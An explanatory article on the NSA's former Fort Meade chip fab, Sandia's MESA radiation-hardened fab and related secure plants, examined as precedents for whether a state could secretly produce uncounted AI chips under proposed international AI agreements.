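# Government-run trusted and classified chip fabs as precedents for secret production

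## What a secure chip plant is, and why secret ones matter for AI agreements

A secure chip plant is a factory that makes computer chips under government security rules. Its staff are cleared, meaning that a government has vetted them and authorised them to handle classified information. Some or all of its chips go into code machines, nuclear weapons, satellites and other equipment whose workings the state wants to keep secret. Chipmakers call a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers a fab. Several states have secure fabs, and the best documented are American.

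These plants have recently become relevant to AI agreements. Researchers who think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have drafted international agreements to limit its development, and most of the drafts rely on counting AI chips. A state that could run a fab without other states finding out would have chips that nobody counts. Secure plants are the closest known precedent for governments making chips in secret. Whether they show that a state could hide a fab depends mainly on whether the governments were hiding the chips or the factory itself.

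### How a chip is made

Every chip begins as data. Designers use software to turn a list of functions into a circuit diagram, and then into a layout that fixes the position of each transistor (a tiny electrical switch) and wire. The layout has to suit the fab that will make the chip. To ensure this, designers use a process design kit, which is specific to one fab and one generation of its technology, according to the US Congressional Research Service primer *Semiconductors and the Semiconductor Industry* (2023). A mask shop then copies the layout, layer by layer, onto chromium-coated glass plates called masks, each of which works as a stencil for light.

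The fab starts with a wafer, a thin disc cut from a rod of very pure silicon. *How are microchips made?*, a guide from the Belgian research centre imec, describes the work as a short cycle. Machines lay a thin film on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical and shine ultraviolet light through a mask to print the pattern of one layer, a step called photolithography. Other machines etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed and add impurities to chosen spots so that the silicon there conducts as a transistor requires. The fab repeats the cycle hundreds of times, first to build the transistors and then the metal wiring that joins them. An advanced processor can take more than 1,000 steps, and the Congressional Research Service puts the average time to complete an order at more than four months.

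All of this happens in a clean room, because even slight contamination can ruin circuits this small. Technicians then test the chips, cut the wafer into individual pieces, and seal each good chip in a package that protects it and connects it to the rest of the device.

A government's secret can leak at every one of these stages. Anyone who holds the design data can work out what the chip does. The masks reproduce the chip's layout in glass and metal, so any fab that makes the chip has its layout. Test engineers have to know how a working chip behaves. In the commercial industry, different firms handle these stages, often in different countries. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a chip can cross borders 70 times during production, and reports that in 2021 the United States had 11% of the world's fabrication capacity and 5% of its capacity for assembly, testing and packaging.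 A secure plant brings at least some of the stages under one set of guards and clearances, and makes it harder for an outsider to tamper with the circuit.

### How to measure a plant

A process node is a generation of chip-making technology, named by a number; smaller numbers mean denser circuits. The number was once the length of the part of the transistor that switches it on and off, but on the newest chips it no longer measures anything physical. Older nodes are often given in microns. One micron is 1,000 nanometres (nm), so a 0.35-micron process is a 350 nm process. Old nodes stay in use for a long time. In 2021, 84% of world capacity was for nodes above 16 nm, according to a market estimate that the Congressional Research Service quotes. Many of the chips in sensors and power supplies don't need a smaller node.

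Wafers come in standard diameters. The most common today is 300 mm (12 inches), many fabs use 200 mm (8 inches), and some older ones use 150 mm (6 inches). Output depends on wafer area, which grows with the square of the diameter, so a 300-mm wafer has four times the area of a 150-mm wafer. Comparing plants fairly therefore means converting their output to 300-mm equivalents.

A wafer start is one blank wafer entering production, and a fab's size is usually measured in wafer starts per month or year. TechInsights' *300mm Fab Capacity to Surpass 10M Wafers per Month in 2025* (2025) projected more than 10 million wafer starts a month worldwide on 300-mm lines alone. *Global 200mm Fabs to Reach Record High Capacity by 2026* (2023), from the industry's trade association, SEMI, forecast 200-mm capacity of more than 7.7 million wafers a month, equal in area to about 3.4 million 300-mm wafers. The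 number of working chips per wafer start depends on chip size, since a wafer holds hundreds of small chips or far fewer large ones, and on the yield, which is the share of chips that work.

Clean rooms are classed by how much dust their air may contain. Under the old US federal standard, which descriptions of older plants generally use, the class is the maximum number of particles at least half a micron wide allowed in a cubic foot of air. A Class 1 room may have one such particle per cubic foot and a Class 100 room a hundred. Half a micron is 500 nm, so one such particle is wider than the finest lines on a 350 nm chip. Fine circuits require a good class, but the class doesn't indicate how many wafers a plant makes, since a very clean room can produce very few.

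### Three things a state can hide

A government may want to hide a chip's design. For example, an agency that orders a cipher chip for a military radio may not mind the public knowing that it makes such chips, or where, as long as no outsider learns the circuit.

It may also want to hide the customer or the quantity. For example, the American chipmaker Intel was awarded roughly $3 billion under Secure Enclave, a Defense Department program to secure advanced chips for national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The award and the company's fabs are public knowledge, but which weapons the chips will go into, and how many each will take, can stay secret. Both this case and the cipher chip are classified production, in which the design, purpose or quantity of the chips is secret but the plant itself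 may be publicly known.

Hiding the plant itself is a different task, and the familiar examples are nuclear. Iran disclosed its enrichment plant at Fordow in a letter to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, shortly before Western governments announced the plant's existence. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) cites a report that Iran sent the letter only after learning that Western intelligence already knew about the plant. The equivalent in chip-making is a covert fab, whose existence or true output a state hides from other states in breach of an agreement to declare it.

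A treaty violator would need a covert fab. A secret design would help little, since the violator could copy a well-known AI chip, and a secret customer would help only if the chips had already gone uncounted. Secrecy about quantity is the easiest to misunderstand. A defence ministry that does not publish how many chips it buys hides the number from newspapers and rival intelligence services, but a violator with a declared fab has to hide it from inspectors who have a right to examine the machines, the purchase records and the lorries leaving the gate.

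### Why the agreements start at the fab

No agreement of this kind is in force, but some of the drafts are detailed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to ban AI training above a set amount of computation and to monitor every sizeable cluster of AI chips. The threshold for clusters is low, at the computing power of 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Monitoring of new chips would begin at fabrication and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips were in a declared facility. It would also cover makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. A plant whose output inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

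Verifying an AI agreement has to rely mainly on counting chips at the fab, because there are few fabs and a great many places to put a computer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate the newest AI chips. Once a chip has gone missing, it is hard to tell from any other computer at a distance. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

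Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if that count is complete, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement takes effect, because no new ones can go missing afterwards. An undeclared fab would undo this by producing uncounted chips year after year. Scher and colleagues are stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips because an AI chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can supply new ones for many. Under their draft, members could normally sell one another chips, but selling a chip-making machine would need the consensus of the agreement's governing council.

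Proposals for finding an undeclared fab are similar. Baker proposes that states look for signs of construction using satellites and other intelligence, monitor suppliers' sales of chip-making machines and materials, and demand inspections of suspicious sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) adds checking customs records and protecting and paying whistleblowers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists controls on chip-making equipment and wafers.

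Watching suppliers looks most promising for the most advanced chips, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the printing method used for the latest generations. Older generations do not need those machines, so a state content with older chips would escape this check. Wasil and colleagues also describe a way around each of the other methods. The one they give for customs analysis is to make the chips domestically, which a covert fab would allow.

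A state could also cheat inside a declared fab by under-reporting what its machines produce or by installing extra machines that it never declared. To detect this, Baker proposes instruments on the equipment, checks of the building against its plans to find secret rooms, and monitoring of everything that passes the perimeter. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also estimate the fab's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. A state that cheated this way would have to deceive inspectors who were already in the building. But of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six would track chip production and only three include fab inspections.

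Nuclear experience suggests that undeclared plants are harder to detect than cheating at declared ones. Baker finds no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, but the same system repeatedly failed to detect facilities that states had not declared. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency began investigating hidden sites mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence services. However, Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a fab able to make frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex to build covertly.

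Existing secure plants would complicate any such agreement. A state could declare a fab but keep inspectors out of part of it on the legitimate ground that the work there is classified. Scher and colleagues allow for less foreign access at sensitive data centres, but they leave the methods for monitoring fabs to an annex that negotiators would still have to write.

### The three American arrangements

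The United States has obtained its secret chips in three ways. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes, built its own fab at its headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, has a fab in its MESA complex that makes radiation-hardened chips, which keep working under the radiation of space or a nuclear explosion. Under the Trusted Foundry Program, the Defense Department turned to commercial plants, where staff with security clearances handle sensitive orders on lines that may also serve ordinary customers. The department accredits the companies and laboratories that design, make or package such chips as trusted suppliers.

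Much of the demand in all three cases has been for application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips designed for one task and often needed only in small numbers. An AI project instead needs thousands of copies of the same large chip. No agreement obliged the United States to declare any of these plants, so none of them was a covert fab, however little the government disclosed about the work inside. They are evidence about classified production, and only indirectly about a violator's prospects. They show how large and advanced such plants became, what they cost, and how much of this outsiders could see.

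## The National Security Agency's own chip plant

From 1991 until about 2006, the National Security Agency (NSA) made chips at its Fort Meade headquarters, in a fab called the Special Processing Laboratory. The plant made masks, processed wafers, and packaged and tested the chips, so the NSA could turn a secret circuit design into a finished chip without sending it off site. The fullest account is *Microelectronics Chip Manufacturing* (1995), an audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General that the department released in 2024 with many passages deleted.

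### Why the agency wanted its own fab

NSA decided in fiscal 1983 that it needed a plant for classified ASICs, and Congress received a written justification for the building in January 1983. According to the auditors, the companies that could make good ASICs did not want to comply with NSA's security requirements and delivery schedules. NSA has described its chips as usually highly classified and produced in small lots, so a company would have had little to gain from vetting staff and guarding masks to make a few wafers.

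The designs needed protection because one chip could hold a whole code system. Bamford's *Body of Secrets* (2001), a history of the agency, explains that designers could by then fit a million or more transistors on silicon much smaller than a dime, enough to hold complete encryption algorithms. Anyone who got hold of such a chip could take it apart and study the system. One NSA employee told Bamford that buying these parts from outside was "a nightmare". According to another unnamed source in the book, the agency coated its chips so that an attempt to open one would rip out the top layer of the circuit.

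Bamford also attributes the plant to fear of depending on Japan. In 1986 the Japanese company Kyocera, which supplied critical components for 171 of the 196 kinds of chip that NSA used, stopped making one of those components, a ceramic package, without warning. Two years later a panel that included NSA's director of supercomputer research worried that Japanese firms could hold back American supercomputer makers by withholding parts. The dates don't support Bamford's explanation, because NSA had identified the need for the plant in fiscal 1983 and started building in 1986. Fear of Japan may have helped to keep the project funded, but the trouble with American commercial suppliers came first.

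Some of the plant's work was not especially secret. In a text for its own museum, NSA wrote that it opened the plant because the commercial market had difficulty meeting its needs and because some of the chips were highly classified. Rhea reported in *NSA seeking new business for in-house CMOS wafer fab* in December 1998 that the plant was originally meant to serve NSA's own intelligence work, particularly by supplying old components that commercial firms could not or would not make. (CMOS is the standard type of chip circuit.) An intelligence agency keeps some equipment running for decades, and a chipmaker has little reason to keep an old production line open for one customer's spare parts.

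### The building and the production line

The plant occupied a windowless 60,000-square-foot building, according to Bamford. Of that, 20,000 square feet (about 1,900 square metres) was class 10 clean room. Rhea also mentions a 4,800-square-foot packaging area at class 1000, a much looser cleanliness standard.

The auditors describe shops for mask-making, wafer fabrication, assembly and testing, so nearly every stage at which a design could leak was inside one facility. Rhea reports that NSA staff would also design an ASIC for a customer who had no finished layout, working from anything between a block diagram and a complete set of drawings.

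NSA got its manufacturing technology from National Semiconductor, a large Californian chipmaker, which equipped the plant and supplied its production processes for six-inch (150-mm) wafers. NSA staff looked into a military program for low-volume chip-making but did not pursue it because they already had National Semiconductor's technology. An outside company therefore knew what machines the plant had and what generation of chip they could make, though it could know this without learning what any of the chips did.

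Bamford wrote in 2001 that the plant employed several hundred people, the only workforce figure in the main accounts. In a companion report of 1994, the Inspector General criticised the extra pay that NSA gave employees for working near toxic chemicals and gases at the plant and at the agency's microelectronics research laboratory. The auditors thought that safety controls had already made the danger negligible in much of the work. The released summary omits how many employees received the extra pay and how much ending it would save.

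The released audit doesn't give an annual running cost either, and *Defense Microelectronics* (2005), a survey of eight military and government-funded chip facilities by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, doesn't give one. As a rough estimate based on ordinary American engineering and technical salaries, a staff of several hundred alone would have cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

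### Who ran it, when it opened and what it cost

Accounts disagree about who operated the plant. According to the Inspector General, National Semiconductor ran it until January 1991, when NSA took operational control. But a trade report that Olsen (1997) forwarded to a mailing list describes the fab as run by National Semiconductor, and Rhea reports that the company had operated it continuously since 1990. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) also names the company as operator, but it cites Rhea's report, which it dates to 1 December 1998, so it adds no independent evidence.

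Both versions could be accurate. The auditors examined what they call the plant's operational support contract, and a contractor's staff can run the machines day to day while the agency decides what to make. The argument over hazard pay shows that NSA employees worked there too. The plant most likely had a mixed workforce under NSA management throughout the 1990s, although the agency may have handed more of the operation back to the company after the audit.

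Sources date the plant differently mostly because they count different events as its start. The audit's summary says NSA built the plant in 1985, but its main text dates construction to 1986 through 1990 and full operation to January 1991. The main text is more specific and fits the other evidence better. NSA's museum text and Bamford also give 1991. Rhea and Blessing give 1990, when the building was complete and National Semiconductor was already working in it.

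Bamford puts the plant's cost at $85 million, the Inspector General at about $125 million and Rhea at more than $200 million. The Inspector General's figure is the best for the original plant, because the auditors had access to NSA's records and stated that it covered construction and the installation of the manufacturing equipment. Bamford and Rhea don't explain what their figures cover. Bamford's may be for the building alone, and Rhea's may include machines that NSA bought later, since the plant had moved to finer circuits by 1998.

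Each of these sums was modest for a fab. The Inspector General put the cost of a commercial plant at between $175 million and $1 billion, depending on size. English reported in *National Semiconductor's new 200 mm fab rises despite record winter* that the company spent $820 million in the mid-1990s on a fab in Maine for 200-mm wafers. That plant was due to come on line a record 23 months after ground-breaking, with its first production about six months later. NSA needed more than four years from the start of construction to full operation, and about eight from identifying the need. The audit does not explain why NSA's smaller plant took longer.

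### An underused plant

The Inspector General's auditors worked from February 1993 to March 1994, when the plant had been fully operational for two to three years. They concluded that NSA was not making full use of it. The released text omits the figures for capacity and workload, so the amount of unused capacity is unknown. The auditors attributed the underuse to NSA's managers, who had not considered using the plant for unclassified chips and went on buying those from commercial firms.

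The auditors recommended that the NSA determine whether the plant could also make unclassified chips. The agency replied that it would first have to review its purchasing policy, and promised to finish by 25 May 1995. The auditors accepted this and said they could not put a value on the commercial orders the plant might replace.

The Air Force, commenting on a draft, objected to a broader version of the recommendation. It argued that a commercial plant would often make unclassified chips more cheaply because it spreads labour and overheads across many more orders. This is hard to dispute when comparing full costs. But NSA was already paying for the clean room, machines and staff, so while they stood idle, an extra wafer would have cost the agency little beyond materials. The auditors' advice therefore made sense for the existing plant, although the Air Force's argument was a better guide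 to whether anyone should build another.

The plant would have had difficulty finding enough work in any case. From a sample of 366 contracts, the auditors estimated that Defense Department organisations bought fewer than 8,000 ASICs in fiscal 1993. Most of the department's chips arrived already mounted on circuit boards, and the organisations that ordered the boards usually did not know which chips were on them or how many, so a fab could not easily win orders from them.

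NSA sought customers anyway. It had exhibited at specialised conferences since 1993, and in 1997 and 1998 it expanded to larger military electronics shows. In the report that Olsen forwarded, Terry Brown, NSA's deputy chief of microelectronics, said any customer would still need a government sponsor at some level. But at a conference that year, representatives of two military chip makers, Harris Semiconductor and UTMC, asked how and why a secret government agency would compete with them.

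By late 1998 the plant's outside customers included the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which wanted radiation-hardened chips for spacecraft; a naval research centre in San Diego; and Sandia, which had its own fab. NSA was advertising the fab, but it kept most of its chip designs secret and would identify the other customers only as "the intelligence community".

### What the plant made

The best figures for output come from a sales talk that Leland Miller, NSA's marketing director for microelectronics, gave at a conference in Virginia Beach in October 1998. Rhea reported them as follows:

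| Measure | Figure in late 1998 |
|---|---|
| Typical wafer starts | 1,000 six-inch wafers a month |
| Annual output | 450,000 chips, up from 350,000 a year earlier |
| Designs in production at one time | About 150 |
| Feature sizes | 1, 0.8 and 0.5 micron |
| Yield | About 15% for large chips, 80 to 90% for small ones |
| Normal delivery | 12 weeks from receiving the design data |
| Urgent delivery | 3 weeks |

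A salesman has some incentive to exaggerate his plant's output, but these figures are modest. A thousand six-inch wafers have the same area as 250 of today's 300-mm wafers, so the plant's yearly production was equivalent to about 3,000 of the larger wafers. The figures are also plausible, because the plant made about 37 chips for every wafer it started, and the Inspector General had described 30 to 40 chips per wafer as usual for the industry. Production had grown greatly from the roughly 3,000 chips of the plant's first days, when it worked only at 1 micron.

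The plant handled an unusually large number of designs for its output. If a typical order took 12 weeks, at most about 2,800 wafers were in progress at once, or fewer than 20 for each design. According to the Inspector General, chipmakers normally processed wafers in batches of 25 to 50, so the average NSA design did not fill one batch. The average design accounted for at most about 3,000 chips a year. A commercial fab makes money by using the same masks on thousands of wafers, whereas NSA's plant had to keep changing masks and settings for customers who might want a few hundred working parts and never order again.

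Large chips had a lower yield than small ones because a larger area is more likely to contain a speck of dust or a flaw, and one flaw can ruin the chip. At a yield of 15%, the plant threw away more than five large chips for every one it could use. Miller said this yield was comparable to the industry average, so it was no sign of poor work at NSA. Because of the low yield on large chips, the total of 450,000 probably consisted mainly of small ones.

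The plant's technology was several years behind that of the leading commercial fabs. *NSA Wafer Fab* (1994), a post to a mailing list, put the best commercial fabs at 0.4 micron and noted that Intel was spending $1.3 billion on a 0.25-micron plant for 1996 or 1997. NSA was still at 0.5 micron in late 1998, and much of its work was on old 1-micron products. It planned to move to 0.22 micron by July 2000, with six layers of metal wiring instead of two or three.

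### The $1.7 billion upgrade and the closure

It is unclear whether NSA completed that jump. In February 2005 the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2005), which explained a research budget request to Congress, described the plant as unable to supply the cutting-edge chips that NSA needed. A month later GAO classed the plant as working on leading-edge technology, but it was comparing the plant with a military fab in Sacramento that specialises in obsolete chips, and almost any plant would look advanced in that comparison. The department was asking for money to buy chips elsewhere, so it had reason to emphasise the plant's limits. However, its description is more specific than GAO's and is consistent with NSA's decision to close the plant.

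The department estimated that an initial upgrade to keep pace with NSA's next generation of requirements would cost $1.7 billion, and called this "beyond NSA's means". Before adjusting for inflation, that was more than 13 times what the Inspector General had reported for building and equipping the original plant. The Inspector General had also warned in 1995 that a chip plant could become technologically obsolete in about three years, so NSA would soon have had to pay for another upgrade.

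GAO's survey includes the same $1.7 billion in a table of each facility's estimated cost to replace its equipment. Sandia reported $250 million, and the other six facilities reported between $12 million and $42 million each. According to a footnote, NSA's figure also includes upgrades to the building, and GAO's text makes clear that the purpose was to produce the next generation of chips. The figure is therefore the price of a substantially new fab and is a poor measure of the old one's value, so the table does not show that NSA had far more machinery than all the others put together. GAO also took its numbers from the facilities themselves, so its report does not independently confirm NSA's estimate.

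NSA chose to close the plant and have IBM make its classified chips under contract. GAO reported that the closure was planned for 2006. NSA's director had ordered wafer production and mask-making to continue at least through fiscal 2006, which ended on 30 September. The Department of Defense's *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2006) restated the order that February, when the plant was evidently still open.

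The later evidence is less direct. NSA's internal notice *Interested in Microelectronics Products?* (27 October 2006) invited staff to a symposium where IBM would present its technologies and explain how to obtain them. This fits a plant that had just closed, but NSA could also have held such an event while its plant was still running. In its fiscal 2011 budget text, the Department of Defense reported that NSA had "successfully looked to commercial sources". A column in the trade outlet I-Connect007 confirms that the Fort Meade fab shut down after upgrades became too expensive, but gives no date.

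In September 2008, NSA's museum text still described the plant in the present tense, with chips in production in its class 10 clean room. This is weak evidence against the budget documents and GAO's report, because a museum can easily leave an old text unrevised. The plant most likely stopped production in the last months of 2006 or soon afterwards, about 16 years after it became fully operational.

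## Sandia's MESA plant and the other small government fabs

Sandia National Laboratories designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons at Kirtland Air Force Base in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Some of those parts are chips that Sandia makes in its own fab. The federal government owns the laboratory, which a Lockheed Martin subsidiary ran under contract until 2017 and a Honeywell subsidiary has run since. Sandia's fab makes far fewer chips than NSA's plant did, but it has lasted much longer. It dates from 1988 and still makes chips, although its most important machines are now often out of service.

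### Chips for warheads

The chips go into a weapon's arming, fuzing and firing system, which sends the signals that start the nuclear explosion. They may have to work while another nuclear weapon explodes nearby. Engineers call this level of protection "strategic hardening", and it is more demanding than most satellites need.

Sandia set up its first laboratory for radiation-hardened chips in 1972 and its first fab in 1976, according to a timeline in McCormick's *Nanodevices and Micro Technology* (2015). In 1985 it designed and built chips for Galileo, NASA's probe to Jupiter. In 1988 it completed the present silicon fab, which it called the Microelectronics Development Laboratory.

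MESA (Microsystems Engineering, Science and Applications) is the larger complex that now includes the 1988 fab. In 2006 Sandia added a second fab there, the MicroFab, which makes devices from compounds such as gallium arsenide instead of silicon. The 1988 fab still makes the silicon chips.

Sandia makes these chips itself because the security requirements are strict and the quantities are small, reasons similar to NSA's. In Sandia Lab News' *Pioneering trusted microelectronics for national security* (2025), the laboratory's director, Laura McGill, calls MESA "the nation's only source of trusted strategic rad-hardened microelectronics".

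American companies can make radiation-hardened chips for uses other than warheads. In 2005 GAO found two, BAE Systems and Honeywell, that could meet the radiation requirements of both the Energy and Defense Departments, and it listed Sandia as their backup. Sandia officials told GAO that the Defense Department had not asked them to produce chips in recent years. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, a budget request from 2026, identifies MESA only as the approved source of hardened chips for warheads. Companies probably lack a commercial reason to meet warhead requirements for a few thousand parts.

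A rule also forbids Sandia to compete with industry (Sanchez and Molley 2016, *Microelectronics Overview*). NSA had no such clear boundary when it promoted its fab at trade shows and annoyed military chipmakers. Sandia does accept outside work, and since 2010 it has let outside customers share wafers, with several designs on one set of masks, so that each customer pays only part of the cost.

### How a chip survives radiation

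Radiation knocks electrons loose as it passes through a chip. Some of the resulting charge gets trapped in the chip's insulating layers and builds up, which engineers call the total-dose effect. With enough trapped charge, a transistor no longer switches off fully and leaks current.

Other effects are sudden. A single heavy particle, such as a cosmic ray, leaves a narrow trail of charge that can flip a stored 0 to a 1. A nuclear explosion produces a burst of gamma rays and X-rays that releases charge throughout the chip at once. The surge of current can disrupt the circuit or burn it out.

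Sandia's production process, CMOS7, protects against the sudden effects partly by using silicon-on-insulator wafers, in which a thin film of silicon lies on a buried layer of oxide. In an ordinary chip, the transistors sit at the surface of solid silicon and can collect charge from well below them. In CMOS7, the transistors are in the thin film, and the oxide separates them from most of the charge released underneath.

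The buried oxide also traps charge, which can open a leakage path along the bottom of the film. Sandia interrupts this path with a transistor structure it calls the Busfet, in which one terminal stops short of the oxide. Sandia National Laboratories' *Rad-Hard Electronics and Trusted Services* lists two further protections: every transistor has a connection that lets stray charge drain away, and added resistors slow the circuit's response so that a brief pulse fades before it can flip a stored bit.

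These protections take up space and some reduce speed, so a company making phone or computer chips has no reason to include them. A more advanced commercial process would not necessarily give Sandia a better warhead chip.

### An old node, partly by choice

CMOS7 is a 350 nm process, a generation leading commercial fabs reached in the mid-1990s. Sandia National Laboratories defends it mainly as suited to analogue circuits, which work with continuously varying voltages instead of just 0s and 1s. Such circuits often need pairs of transistors that behave identically, and large transistors match better because tiny manufacturing variations average out over their area. Large transistors also tolerate a higher supply voltage, 3.3 volts in CMOS7, which lets a circuit handle a wider range of signal strengths.

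Sandia adds that larger devices are more likely to survive radiation, shock and changes in temperature. Its own technical description is more mixed on radiation. Sandia reports that chips below 90 nm meet total-dose requirements more easily, but that single particles and radiation bursts become harder to deal with. The thinner insulating layers of a small transistor trap less charge, but it also takes less stray charge to flip the bit that the transistor helps to store. Engineers can still make hardened chips at finer nodes, though they have to solve different problems, so the analogue argument is the better reason for staying at 350 nm.

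Sandia's equipment also suggests that the node was partly a choice. The lab's *Capabilities Overview*, which seems to date from about 2015, lists a photolithography machine that can print features as small as 110 nm, so its machines would have allowed a finer process.

Besides printing smaller features, Sandia has to show that the resulting chips work reliably and survive radiation before it can put them in a weapon, and this has taken many years. In 2016 it was developing a hardened 180 nm process, CMOS8, and considering 90 nm for the longer term. It made its first programmable chips in CMOS8 in fiscal 2018, according to Sandia's *MESA FY18 Accomplishments* (2018). Sandia has since announced that the process reached level five on the nine-level scale of technical readiness and level four for manufacturing readiness, which is well short of routine production.

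When Sandia needs circuits much denser than MESA can make, it can design them for someone else's fab. By 2016 its engineers had designed chips for processes as fine as 14 nm.

### Size, staff and output

Published figures for MESA's size range from 12,500 to 400,000 square feet because they cover different things:

- The silicon fab has 12,500 square feet (about 1,160 square metres) of class 1 clean room, a figure that both GAO and Sandia give.
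- Its entire clean room covers 30,000 square feet in 22 bays, each with its own air supply, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Microelectronics Development Laboratory Facilities*, a web page archived in 2009.
- The silicon fab and the MicroFab together cover 65,000 square feet.
- The whole complex, with its laboratories and offices, covers 400,000.

NSA's plant had 20,000 square feet of class 10 clean room space. Sandia's best clean room is smaller but ten times cleaner by the old federal standard.

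The difference in output is much larger. In September 2016 Sanchez and Molley put the silicon fab's production at 1,000 six-inch wafer starts a year, or about four each working day. NSA's plant started 1,000 wafers a month in 1998. Sandia's yearly production had the same total area as 250 of today's 300-mm wafers.

Sandia delivered few finished chips even for the small number of wafers it started. McCormick counted more than 25,000 hardened ASICs delivered by mid-2015, and Sanchez and Molley counted more than 30,000 some 14 months later. These rounded totals suggest that Sandia delivered roughly 5,000 chips a year, or about five for each wafer started. A six-inch wafer has room for about 90 chips even at 12 mm square, the size of one of Sandia's larger designs, so most of the silicon must not have ended up in these deliveries. Some wafers were for research, prototypes and other customers,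 some chips failed or were used up in testing, and Sandia kept many wafers in storage.

*MESA complex starts largest production series in its history* (Holmes, 2015) reports that the MESA fab began making wafers in October 2014 for the B61-12 bomb, the W88 warhead and a new fuze for the W87 warhead. Managers planned to build many wafers early and store them until other staff were ready to cut, package and test the chips. Preparations had started in July 2011 and involved more than 100 people and a checklist of 1,000 items.

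The three weapons needed only ten ASIC designs in total. Seven began as base wafers, which staff later customised for a particular product. This saved work and meant that an unfinished wafer revealed less about the final circuit.

The fab was due to make these chips until 2018, and Sandia's list of achievements for that year includes "life of program" wafer builds, which suggests that the fab made a weapon program's entire supply in advance. At 1,000 wafer starts a year, the whole campaign would have used at most a little over 4,000 six-inch wafers, even if the fab had made nothing else. That is the area of about 1,000 modern 300-mm wafers. The campaign was the largest production run in MESA's history, with more than three times the volume of the previous one, for the W76-1 warhead.

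According to the Department of Energy, MESA had produced more than 300,000 parts across 43 products by 2026. That total includes simple transistors and other devices from the MicroFab as well as ASICs. By comparison, NSA's marketing director had reported that Fort Meade produced 450,000 chips in a single year.

The workforce is large for such a small output. McCormick and Sanchez and Molley both report more than 650 employees, in 2015 and 2016 respectively. Their figure covers the entire complex, including researchers and circuit designers, and they don't say how many people work in the silicon fab. Sandia says "highly cleared" staff run more than 150 sets of equipment in three shifts, 24 hours a day, five days a week. The Defense Department has accredited the fab as a trusted supplier in its strictest category, which allows it to make classified chips.

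A fab needs equipment for every process step, and people who can operate and repair that equipment, no matter how few wafers it makes. A state that wanted only a few thousand chips a year would still have to build most of a normal production line.

### The cost of keeping an old fab running

In 2015 MESA was receiving about $50 million a year in base funding from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Holmes attributes the figure to Paul Raglin, a senior manager at the plant. The W88 and B61 programs paid for additional staff and materials.

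Base funding came to about $50,000 for each silicon wafer started. This is only a rough guide to what a wafer cost, because the money also supported the MicroFab and research, and it doesn't include what the weapon programs paid. A commercial chipmaker could not survive with such costs, but a nuclear weapons program can accept them because it buys so few chips.

Raglin also reported a plan to spend $150 million over seven years to replace old machines and move to eight-inch wafers by about 2020. An eight-inch wafer has nearly 1.8 times the area of a six-inch one, but Sandia had little need for the extra area. The more likely motive was that equipment makers had moved on to larger wafers.

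Sandia moved the target date up to 2018 and listed the eight-inch conversion among that year's achievements, along with a "ramp-down" of the silicon fab. A later Sandia news release, *Sandia to help propel US semiconductor manufacturing*, shows an eight-inch wafer made at MESA for research on a new kind of device. This confirms that the plant can process the larger size, but not that all weapons production has moved to it.

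Age remained the plant's main problem despite the new equipment. The Department of Energy reported in 2026 that many of MESA's buildings and machines had passed the end of their useful lives, and that the silicon fab was in the worst condition. The fab was designed for research, and Sandia later adapted it for production.

The department is most worried about two photolithography machines. Every silicon chip depends on them, because a wafer passes through photolithography 28 to 44 times during production. The original manufacturer no longer supports either machine. They were out of service for an average of 27.8% of the time in 2023 and 65.7% in 2024. The 2024 figure was unusually high because Sandia had shut one machine down for an 18-month project to replace an obsolete tool that it relied on. If both machines failed, production would stop, and the department says the modernisation of American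 nuclear weapons would stop too.

The workload is light, so the difficulty is reliability. At 1,000 wafers a year, the two machines would have to handle about 110 to 170 wafer passes each working day, and even an old photolithography machine can process dozens of wafers an hour.

Sandia cannot install new machines in the same place because modern ones are too large and heavy for the 1988 building. The department therefore wants to build an extension of about 30,000 square feet, including 6,700 square feet of clean room for four new photolithography machines. It expects the specialised equipment to take about 30 months to arrive.

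| | Plan in the fiscal 2026 budget | Plan in the fiscal 2027 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $400 million | $420 million |
| Completion | Late 2031 | Late 2033 |

Congress authorised the project for fiscal 2026 but provided no money, which delayed it and raised the cost. Outside reviewers had also found the earlier estimates too optimistic. For fiscal 2027 the department requested $51 million to begin the design and order the first machines.

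In 2005, GAO reported an estimate of $250 million for replacing all of the silicon fab's equipment. The department now expects to pay considerably more than that, before adjusting for inflation, to replace the equipment for one manufacturing step and build space for it.

Sandia once had more ambitious plans. McCormick's timeline includes a new radiation-hardened foundry in 2027, and in 2016 Sanchez and Molley wrote that Sandia was considering 12-inch (300-mm) equipment. The 2027 budget request lists another project, the Microelectronic Components Capability, among the department's long-term plans, but for now the department is trying to keep the 1988 fab working into the 2030s.

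MESA's difficulties also show how much a secure fab depends on outside companies. Sandia can control who enters the clean room and who sees the designs, but it cannot make its own photolithography machines or force a manufacturer to keep supporting them. A state running a covert fab would depend on these companies too, and would have to hide its orders as well.

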